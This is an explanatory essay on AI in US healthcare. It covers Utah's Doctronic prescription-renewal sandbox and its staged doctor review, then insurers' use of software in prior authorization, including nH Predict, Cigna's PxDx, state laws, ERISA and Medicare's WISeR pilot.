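Utah can temporarily waive rules for companies that want to test AI, an arrangement often called a regulatory sandbox. In January 2026, the state launched a pilot with Doctronic, whose AI chatbot renews prescriptions. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms.

Doctronic may renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs, including contraceptives, blood thinners and drugs for blood pressure, diabetes and depression, for 30, 60 or 90 days. The AI may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Patients prove their identity, photograph the pill bottle and answer questions about side effects, other medicines and recent illnesses, while the system checks a national pharmacy database. It then renews the prescription or passes the case to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists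 can also ask for a doctor at any point. In January, Medical Economics (2026) reported a fee of $4 per renewal.

The agreement withdraws case review in stages:

| Stage | Patients | What doctors check |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone later | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

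Accounts of stage two differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases during that stage, which would be a much weaker check than the one in the agreement. The pilot was still in stage one seven months after its launch.

### What 97% agreement means

Fierce Healthcare also reports results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the doctor wanted more information instead, a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two doctors thought the renewal was appropriate. Doctors considered the AI overly cautious in 31% of the cases where it did not recommend renewal.

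Out of 100 requests, the AI would approve 72, and neither doctor would be satisfied with about two of those approvals. It would also send about nine patients to a doctor unnecessarily.

The 97% figure is generous. A second doctor reviewed a case only if the first had objected, so second reviews could raise the figure but not lower it. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and could see what the AI had recommended, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. Utah's AI office has since started an independent evaluation. *Healthcare AI*, the office's slides for the state medical board, makes a fairer comparison. It reports that doctors agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other.

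About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had used a published risk scale to assess the cases in which its AI and the doctors disagreed, and rated them minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone trying to trick the system might exploit. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had left most measurements of them for later stages.

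Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would reduce unnecessary referrals but probably increase wrong approvals, and the results from stage one would then describe an earlier version of the system. A European bank needs its supervisor's permission to make a material change to a rating model. Utah could similarly require Doctronic to restart the count of 250 patients after any significant change.

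### The doctors' objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had begun. In a letter of 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members called for the pilot's immediate suspension. They argued that every renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, and that people who keep renewing without reassessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. In an interview with the Associated Press, the board's chair, Alan Smith, gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if the patient has developed a stomach ulcer since the last prescription (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). The American College of Physicians added that a renewal request can be a chance to notice that an illness is getting worse.

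Utah replied the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) concludes that there was no reason to suspend the pilot, since doctors still approved every renewal in advance and the state could cancel it if safety benchmarks were not met. This was a good answer for April, but it doesn't address stage three, the stage that worried the doctors.

In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor and member of the state's advisory group, makes a better argument for the pilot. She points out that renewals are unpaid work for overloaded doctors and that many prescriptions for chronic conditions change little over time. Doctronic goes further in its proposal, saying that doctors often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient.

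The board compares the AI with a doctor who reassesses the patient, while Doctronic compares it with a busy doctor who clicks "approve". If Doctronic's comparison is more accurate, a chatbot that asks every patient about side effects could be an improvement. Nobody has published a direct comparison. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. The obvious way to get that data would have been a trial that randomly assigned patients to the AI or their usual doctor.

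As concessions, the state removed a drug for irregular heartbeats from the list, tightened the requirements on health records and continuity of care, and set up a joint working group with the board. It has also expanded the experiment. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by three more companies, and *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) reports that they include first prescriptions for acne. A first prescription is a bigger step than a refill, because no clinician has yet decided that the drug suits the patient.

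### Bills that would let AI prescribe

Utah can waive its own licensing rules but not federal law. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, but some experts told Perrone that it now falls under the FDA's authority. The executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. An FDA spokesperson said that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbot.

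The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill before Congress, would let an AI system count as a practitioner eligible to prescribe drugs if the state authorises it and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised it. David Schweikert, a Republican from Arizona, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives in January 2025, and it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. It lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. According to Perrone, federal and state laws still limited prescribing to licensed professionals in July 2026.

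The bill's double condition is stricter than Utah's approach, because Doctronic would have to satisfy the FDA as well as the state. But the bill doesn't require anyone to monitor patients afterwards.

State legislators have been more active. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services, many of them based on a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI. Texas and Wyoming have waiver programmes like Utah's.

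### What has to replace the clinician's check

When nobody reviews each case, other safeguards have to replace that review. The three examples vary considerably in how well they do this.

| | MASAI screening | Diabetic eye test | Utah renewals, stage three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose one reader or two | Detect one disease | Renew about 190 drugs |
| Cases a clinician sees | All | Positive results | Those the AI refers, plus a 5–10% sample |
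| How missed errors come to light | Interval cancers | Symptoms, or the next test | Complaints and reported harm |
| Who answers for errors | Radiologist and programme | Maker, by its own undertaking | Company, if the patient sues |

A tool with a narrow task is easier to test. For example, researchers can compare the results of an eye test for one disease with expert readings of the same photographs. A tool that renews prescriptions for 190 drugs is harder to test because the risks differ by drug. Renewing a blood thinner carries different dangers from renewing a cholesterol drug, and an average over all 190 can hide poor performance on one of them.

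Monitoring should measure what happens to patients, as MASAI did. If the software gave a cancer a low score and the only radiologist reading the scan then missed it, perhaps because she trusted the score, MASAI would count it as an interval cancer. Utah has so far measured mainly whether doctors agree with the AI. Doctronic must report any harm "of which Participant becomes aware", but a patient with internal bleeding will go to a hospital, which has no particular reason to tell Doctronic. The state could compare hospital admissions among Doctronic's patients with admissions among similar patients whose own doctors renewed the same drugs.

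Referral rules work only if the tool has the information that should trigger them. Doctronic's AI must refer patients whose answers are complicated or contradictory. But if a patient on a blood thinner doesn't mention her stomach pain, or doesn't connect it with the drug, the AI has no reason to refer her. Access to her health records would help, so Utah examined the question in May in response to the board's concerns.

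Utah can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, but the agreement doesn't name a figure, such as a rate of disagreement or a number of injuries, at which the AI has to stop. Without one, staff may hesitate, as Knight Capital's did when they tried to repair their trading software while it was still running. A health regulator could set such limits beforehand, as trading firms do.

A patient harmed in Utah can still sue Doctronic, but the state has promised not to discipline a Doctronic doctor whose only part in a renewal was to be named as the prescriber. This is fair to the doctor, who would otherwise be blamed for a decision she never made. But it also means that nobody's licence is at risk, so the threat of a lawsuit is the only thing left to keep the company careful.

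### Convenience against rare disasters

Suppose the AI handles 100,000 prescription renewals a year and a doctor needs three minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take 5,000 hours, and checking a 10% sample would take 500. Patients also benefit if faster renewals keep them from running out of medicine, which matters most in places without enough doctors.

Suppose automation prevents a gap in treatment for 2% of patients but causes one additional severe error in every 5,000 renewals. It prevents 100 gaps for each severe error, so it does more good than harm if a severe error is less than 100 times as bad as a gap. With a cholesterol drug, a two-week gap does very little damage, and a wrong renewal is seldom dangerous. With a blood thinner, a gap can cause a stroke and a wrong renewal can cause a fatal bleed. The answer could therefore differ between drugs, which is a reason to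 decide on each class separately instead of moving the whole list to stage three at once.

Utah's stages include too few patients to rule out rare severe errors. If doctors find none among the first 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. If they find none among all 1,250, it could still be as high as 0.24%, or 240 people in every 100,000. Even MASAI, which enrolled more than 100,000 women, did not establish whether a 12% difference in interval cancers was real. Sampling in stage three won't find rare errors quickly either. If one in 5,000 renewals had a severe error, 100,000 renewals would contain about 20, and a 10% sample would include about two of them, after the patients had received the drug.

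This favours starting with drugs for which the worst plausible error is mild, and adding others as outcome data accumulate. It doesn't mean that case review is safer, since tired doctors also make rare, severe mistakes that nobody counts.

### What patients want

A Gallup survey published in November 2026 found that over half of American adults are comfortable with AI making decisions about diagnosis and treatment, but only if a clinician can review and override them (Vaidya, 2026, *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*). Only 36% of primary care clinicians think their patients are comfortable with this, 20 percentage points below the patients' own figure (Yesil, 2026, *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect*).

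*Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026) reports on an October Pew Research Center survey that seems to contradict Gallup. In it, 60% of Americans said they would feel uncomfortable if their own provider relied on AI for their diagnosis and treatment. The wording probably explains much of the difference. Gallup's question mentioned a clinician who could overrule the AI, while "relied on" suggests that the clinician has stopped checking it.

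Gallup's condition is also ambiguous. Some of the people who told Gallup they were comfortable may have imagined a clinician who reviews every decision, while others may have imagined one who is available if something goes wrong. In stage three of the Utah pilot, a patient could always ask for a doctor and a doctor could overrule the AI, but no doctor would review most renewals. Utah requires Doctronic to tell patients they are dealing with AI before it discusses their prescription. The state could also require Doctronic to tell them whether a doctor will check the result.

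## Who decides when an insurer's software judges medical need?

An American patient often can't get a treatment her doctor has recommended until her health insurer agrees to pay for it. Insurers call this approval prior authorization. The doctor's duty is to one patient, while the insurer spends money that belongs to all its members and has to limit what it pays for. The insurer's decision is partly medical, because it depends on whether the patient needs the treatment, and partly financial, like a bank's decision on a loan.

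The National Association of Insurance Commissioners surveyed 93 insurers in 16 states and found that 84% used AI or machine learning, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). The uses included prior authorization.

### From request to appeal

Suppose a 78-year-old woman breaks her hip, and her hospital doctor asks her insurer to cover 30 days of rehabilitation in a nursing facility. The insurer's software compares her with earlier patients and predicts that she will need 17 days. It has no record that she lives alone on the third floor of a building without a lift, which a person could find out and take into account.

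A clinician at the insurer then reviews the case. She has a medical licence, but her job is closer to a loan officer's, since she never treats the patient and only decides whether an institution should pay. Since January 2026, most publicly funded health plans have had to decide urgent requests within 72 hours and others within seven days, according to the science magazine Undark (2026). These deadlines limit how long patients wait, but an insurer can meet them by giving each case less time instead of hiring more reviewers. A reviewer with 100 cases in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each, which isn't enough time to call the hospital and ask about stairs.

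Medicare is the federal insurance programme for people who are over 65 or disabled, and the patient in this example has Medicare Advantage, its privately run version. The government pays her insurer a largely fixed amount for each member, so the insurer also has a financial incentive to spend less on care.

If the reviewer approves only 17 days, the woman can appeal. A doctor at the insurer who took no part in the first decision looks at the case again, and if the insurer still refuses, an independent body reviews it. When an insurer ends a stay that has already begun, the patient may get only two days' notice, and she generally has to request a fast independent review by noon on the day before her cover ends. Someone recovering from a broken hip can easily miss that deadline, or decide not to appeal because she can't risk the bill if she loses.

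### 1.2 seconds per denial

In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months using a system called PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The system checked whether a test or procedure matched a diagnosis for which Cigna would pay, and doctors then signed denials for the mismatches in batches. At that speed, 300,000 denials take about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 25,000 hours if each took five minutes.

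Cigna said that PxDx was simple sorting software, not AI, and that it did not stop anyone from getting care because it checked claims after treatment. The second point is fair, although a denial can still leave the patient with a bill. But the speed of the doctors' reviews is a problem however simple the software is. A doctor cannot exercise medical judgement in 1.2 seconds, and if a mismatch between two codes requires none, the doctor's signature adds nothing.

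Patients sued. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, reports that Cigna was still fighting the case in September. (Potter is a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry.)

### The nH Predict lawsuit

A better-known case concerns nH Predict, a tool that compares a patient with about six million earlier patients to predict how many days of care they will need after leaving hospital. In November 2023, families sued UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary naviHealth built the tool. One patient, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for almost a year of further care, until he died.

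UnitedHealth says that nH Predict is a guide that helps staff tell families and caregivers what support a patient may need, and that the tool does not make coverage decisions. The company says it bases those decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims. He let the families argue that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, because its plan documents said clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions. The company has since had to hand over internal information, according to Potter. As of late September 2026, the case was still going on, and no court had ruled on whether people or software decided to end the care. Humana, another large insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar lawsuit.

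UnitedHealth's reply is hard to reconcile with one of naviHealth's targets. Potter reports that in 2023 naviHealth wanted staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the tool's predictions, and that staff who missed the target risked discipline. If naviHealth measured this as an average, an employee with 50 patients, each predicted to stay 17 days, could allow only 8.5 extra days in total. The woman with the broken hip alone would need 13 extra days. An employee under such a target may have only formal power to override the tool, as the Polish employment advisers did.

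### A 90% reversal rate is not a 90% error rate

In the lawsuit over nH Predict, the plaintiffs allege that about 90% of the denials patients appealed were later reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. News reports and social media posts often describe the first figure as the tool's error rate, but it covers only the denials that were appealed. If both figures are right, patients would have appealed about 200 of every 100,000 denials and won about 180, and nobody knows how many of the other 99,800 were wrong.

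Potter also gives figures for all Medicare Advantage insurers, which denied 3.2 million requests in 2023. The last two rows of this table are calculated from the others, assuming that every reversed denial was the insurer's mistake.

| | nH Predict, as alleged | All Medicare Advantage, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Denials that patients appealed | 0.2% | 12% |
| Appealed denials later reversed | 90% | Over 80% |
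| Reversals as a share of all denials | 0.18% | About 10% |
| Possible share of all denials that were wrong | 0.18% to 99.98% | 10% to 98% |

The people who appeal are probably not typical. Many have an unusually strong case or a doctor willing to spend hours on the paperwork, so the true error rate is likely well below 90%. Some reversals also follow new evidence that the first reviewer never had. But a patient may be too ill to appeal, so the lack of an appeal is not evidence that the insurer was right.

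Measuring the error rate requires checking a random sample of all denials, including those nobody appealed. For a 2022 report, the US health department's inspector general had reviewers examine a random sample of 250 requests that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had denied in one week of June 2019. They found that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules. The study is old and did not single out decisions that involved AI, but its method would work just as well for a tool like nH Predict.

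### Who may refuse

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, issued rules in 2023 that apply to Medicare Advantage plans from 2024, too late to apply to Lokken. An insurer must base its decision about whether care is medically necessary on the patient's individual circumstances, and may not rely on software that ignores them. A health professional must review any denial made on medical grounds. Guidance from 2024 adds that an insurer may use software to predict the length of a stay but may not end the stay on the prediction alone. The insurer of the woman with the broken hip would have to consider how she would manage at home on day 17.

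California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies similar principles to insurers that the state regulates. Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may do so, after considering the patient's own history and her doctor's recommendation. Without the word "modify", an insurer that approves 17 days out of 30 might call its decision an approval. The insurer must also periodically review and revise the tool to make it as accurate as possible.

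Other states have passed their own versions. RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* counts seven states with new rules in 2026. The table combines examples from KFF and PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* (2026).

| State | Rule |
|---|---|
| Illinois | Only a "clinical peer" may deny care as medically unnecessary |
| Alabama | Insurers must make sure that AI-assisted decisions reflect the patient's history and circumstances |
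| Utah | Insurers must tell the state, doctors and members that they use AI |
| Texas | The insurance commissioner may inspect a tool at any time |
| Washington | Insurers must apply tools fairly and without discrimination |
| Georgia, from January 2027 | AI may take part in decisions, but a clinical peer must review a case before any denial |

Most of these laws focus on case review, but the inspections in Texas and the periodic checks in California are forms of model oversight. They are more likely than case review to reveal that a tool consistently predicts stays that are too short. A second Illinois law, in force from 2028, requires a person to review every decision to "downcode" a claim, which means paying for a cheaper service than the one the doctor billed.

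### The limit on state law

State laws don't apply to most workers' health plans. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), a 1974 federal law, exempts employers from most state insurance law if they pay their workers' medical bills themselves. About 6% of plans worked this way in 1974. Roughly two-thirds of covered workers are now in such plans, according to Roosevelt Forward's *How a 1974 Law Made AI-Powered Insurance Denials All But Impossible* (2025).

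Suppose an insurer uses the same software to reject the same operation for two people in California. One works for a small firm that buys insurance, and the other for a large company that pays medical bills itself and hires the insurer to process them. SB 1120 would protect only the employee of the small firm.

The other neighbour has to rely on ERISA, which requires a "full and fair" review of claims. The Department of Labor has not explained what this means for AI. Its rules require a plan to consult a health professional on an appeal that involves medical judgement, but not before the first refusal. If a court later finds the refusal wrong, it can generally order the plan to pay for the operation but not to compensate the patient for harm caused by the delay. A wrongful refusal may therefore cost the plan little more than approving the operation would have.

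ERISA still has some force. KFF describes a case in which the Department of Labor accused a large claims administrator of denying claims in bulk without judging medical need in each one. The administrator agreed to a settlement that set up a fund for the affected patients.

The law professor Jennifer Oliva has proposed that states get around the limit by regulating the software as a product instead of regulating the health plan. Monahan (2026) reviews the proposal favourably in *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials*. Vendors would have to validate a coverage tool before selling it and monitor it afterwards, much as makers of medical devices and banks with credit models already do. This would fill a gap, because existing rules focus more on who signs a denial than on whether the tool works. Oliva accepts that courts might still apply ERISA's exemption to self-insured employers, in which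 case the workers with the least protection would gain nothing.

The federal government may also try to block state laws. The Trump administration has asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws, and a December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that an executive order can't override these laws by itself.

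### Medicare's own experiment

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has rarely required prior authorization. In January 2026 CMS began a six-year test of prior authorization, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. A private technology company handles the reviews in each state. The test covers 13 services, according to *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026). CMS had planned 15 but postponed two.

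| Group | Services |
|---|---|
| Nerve stimulation | Electrical nerve stimulators; stimulation of the sacral, phrenic, vagus and hypoglossal nerves |
| Pain and bone procedures | Epidural steroid injections; lesions of nerve tracts; repair of collapsed vertebrae; fusion of neck vertebrae; keyhole surgery for knee arthritis |
| Other | Incontinence devices; diagnosis and treatment of impotence; skin substitutes for chronic wounds |

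A doctor can ask the company for approval in advance, or treat the patient first and let the company review the claim before Medicare pays. Under CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025), software may approve a request without human review, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. The doctor can then resubmit the request as often as she likes and ask to discuss it with another clinician.

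The company's clinician signs off on the refusal, but Medicare's regular claims contractor formally denies payment. *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit agency, GAO, explains that the contractor approves or denies the claim based on the company's decision.

CMS treats the company's answer to a request as preliminary, so nobody can formally appeal until the doctor has provided the treatment and Medicare has refused to pay for it. Patients who can't risk the bill therefore can't appeal.

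### How a refusal earns money

The companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves when they refuse a request or claim, and nothing when they approve one. Ordinary Medicare contractors recover the cost of their reviews whatever they decide.

To calculate the company's payment, CMS starts with the average amount Medicare used to pay for the service in that region, according to its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*. It reduces this amount to allow for claims Medicare would have refused anyway, takes a percentage, and adjusts the result for the company's accuracy and speed. Nationally, Medicare paid an average of $17,200 for nerve stimulation in 2024, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026). If Medicare would have refused 3% of claims anyway and the company's share were 10% (an invented figure), the company would earn about $1,668 for one refusal.

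CMS withholds or takes back the payment if the doctor gets the refusal reversed. It calls this a safeguard, but the safeguard is weaker than it sounds, because losing the payment only leaves the company where it would have been had it approved the request. Suppose a wrongful refusal also costs the company $150 for a second review when the doctor resubmits. If doctors get a share r of wrongful refusals reversed, the company still gains from them on average when

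(1 − r) × 1,668 > r × 150,

which is true unless r is above about 92%. Across Medicare Advantage, patients get only about 10% of all denials reversed, though the share among wrongful denials must be higher.

CMS's audits are the more serious deterrent. If auditors find many wrong refusals, CMS can reduce or withhold the company's payments, or end its contract. A company's incentive to refuse sound requests therefore depends mainly on how many cases the auditors check and how strict they are. In June, Democrats in Congress pressed CMS to release more data on the pilot (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*).

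### Late letters and long drives

CMS found problems within weeks of the launch. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the programme's records. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes the letters CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March.

| Company and state | Problem | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days instead of three | Took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most causes |
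| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Blamed technical faults and a late start |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and questionable patterns of denials | None in the records |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal still not working after an extended deadline | None in the records |

A rule about who signs refusals doesn't help a patient who receives no decision. In an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, staff reported that procedures they used to complete in about two weeks now took four to eight weeks to get approved. Tahir describes a cattle farmer in Oklahoma who drives two and a half hours each way for spinal injections. On one trip, his clinic told him that he now needed approval, so he had to return about a month later and drove ten hours in total for one injection.

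*New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, concludes that the records show widespread delays and denials and reports of patient harm. Hanson is more cautious, noting that the letters do not establish that anyone lost medically necessary care. Most of the problems in the letters are also administrative failures that a company without AI could have had.

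### The government's case

Doctors in traditional Medicare earn a fee for each service, which gives them a reason to provide too many. Even Yaver (2026), a critic of WISeR, sets out this argument in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*. CMS cites an estimate that Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. Unnecessary surgery can also injure patients, so refusing to cover it sometimes protects them.

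CMS has some evidence that prior authorization can save money safely. An evaluation of its requirement for repeated, non-emergency ambulance rides found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. Software could also shorten the wait for approval. A Massachusetts insurer reported that an AI tool for hip and knee procedures let it process 88% of requests immediately.

The most striking figures, those on skin substitutes, are a poor argument for WISeR. Traditional Medicare's spending on these products rose from about $510 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024, but KFF found that most of the increase came from higher prices, which prior authorization does not directly affect. CMS introduced a fixed price in January and expects that change alone to cut the spending by nearly 90%.

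Neprash and Barnett published the first independent results on WISeR in JAMA in October. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, reports that in the first six months, epidural injections fell by about 15% relative to other states and the other WISeR services by about 20%. The programme probably caused the fall, because services that CMS had planned to include but didn't showed no significant change. The fall may have been larger among patients whose doctors needed approval, because the data included patients outside Medicare.

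The effect weakened in the second three months, perhaps because doctors learned what the companies wanted to see. More importantly, Neprash and Barnett could not tell whether the avoided procedures would have been wasteful, because refusing requests at random would also reduce the number of injections. CMS could find out by having independent doctors examine a random sample of refused requests, and by following the patients to see whether they later needed surgery or stronger painkillers.

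GAO concluded in May that CMS should have submitted WISeR to Congress before starting it. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal the programme. Its current funding runs out on 11 December, and opponents could try to end the programme in the next spending bill.

### Automatic approval, human refusal

WISeR and Georgia's new law both let software approve care quickly but require a clinician for any refusal. There are good reasons for this difference, even though a wrong approval wastes money and may expose a patient to needless surgery.

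Suppose doctors submit 1,000 requests, of which 850 meet the criteria. The software approves 800, including 20 that it should have refused. It sends the other 200 to a clinician, and 70 of those meet the criteria. As in earlier examples, the clinician corrects 60% of the software's errors and overturns 4% of its good advice.

| | Errors removed | Errors added |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician reviews the 200 proposed refusals | 42 wrong refusals | 5 wrong approvals |
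| Clinician also reviews the 800 approvals | 12 wrong approvals | 31 wrong refusals |

Reviewing the proposed refusals is worthwhile. At $50 per review, it costs $10,000, or about $240 for each patient who gets care the software would have wrongly refused. Reviewing the approvals costs another $40,000 and adds more errors than it removes, because only 2.5% of the approvals were wrong. The online lender in the earlier example could not afford to review every refusal, but a medical procedure is usually worth far more to the patient than a small loan.

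The treating doctor has already judged that the patient needs the treatment, so a second clinician decides only when the software disagrees with the doctor. This is close to a procedure that Berger and colleagues found to work better than giving people the AI's advice, but in their version the second person had not seen either answer. An insurer's clinician knows what the doctor wants, and because she sees only requests that the software did not approve, she knows its answer too. Insurers could weaken the signal from the software by mixing in some requests that it would have approved, and by hiding its reasons until she has recorded her own view.

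Insurers pay for wrong approvals, so they have much more reason to look for those than for wrong refusals, especially when few patients appeal. A legal duty to have a clinician review refusals therefore adds a check where the insurer's own interest protects patients least.

The benefit of these rules depends on how carefully the clinician reads the file. If she signed all 200 refusals without reading them, 70 patients would wrongly go without care instead of 28, and the insurer's records would still show a clinician's name on every refusal. Many insurers promised in 2025 that medical professionals would review denials made on clinical grounds, but Cigna's doctors had already signed the PxDx denials. Regulators could require insurers to record what the clinician read and for how long, and have independent doctors recheck a random sample of refusals each year.

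They could also change who gains from a refusal. An insurer should not pay or discipline its reviewers according to how many days of care they allow. CMS could pay the WISeR companies a fixed fee for each decision and reduce it for both wrong approvals and wrong refusals. The companies would then have less reason to look for waste, but they would no longer earn $1,668 by refusing care to a patient who qualifies.
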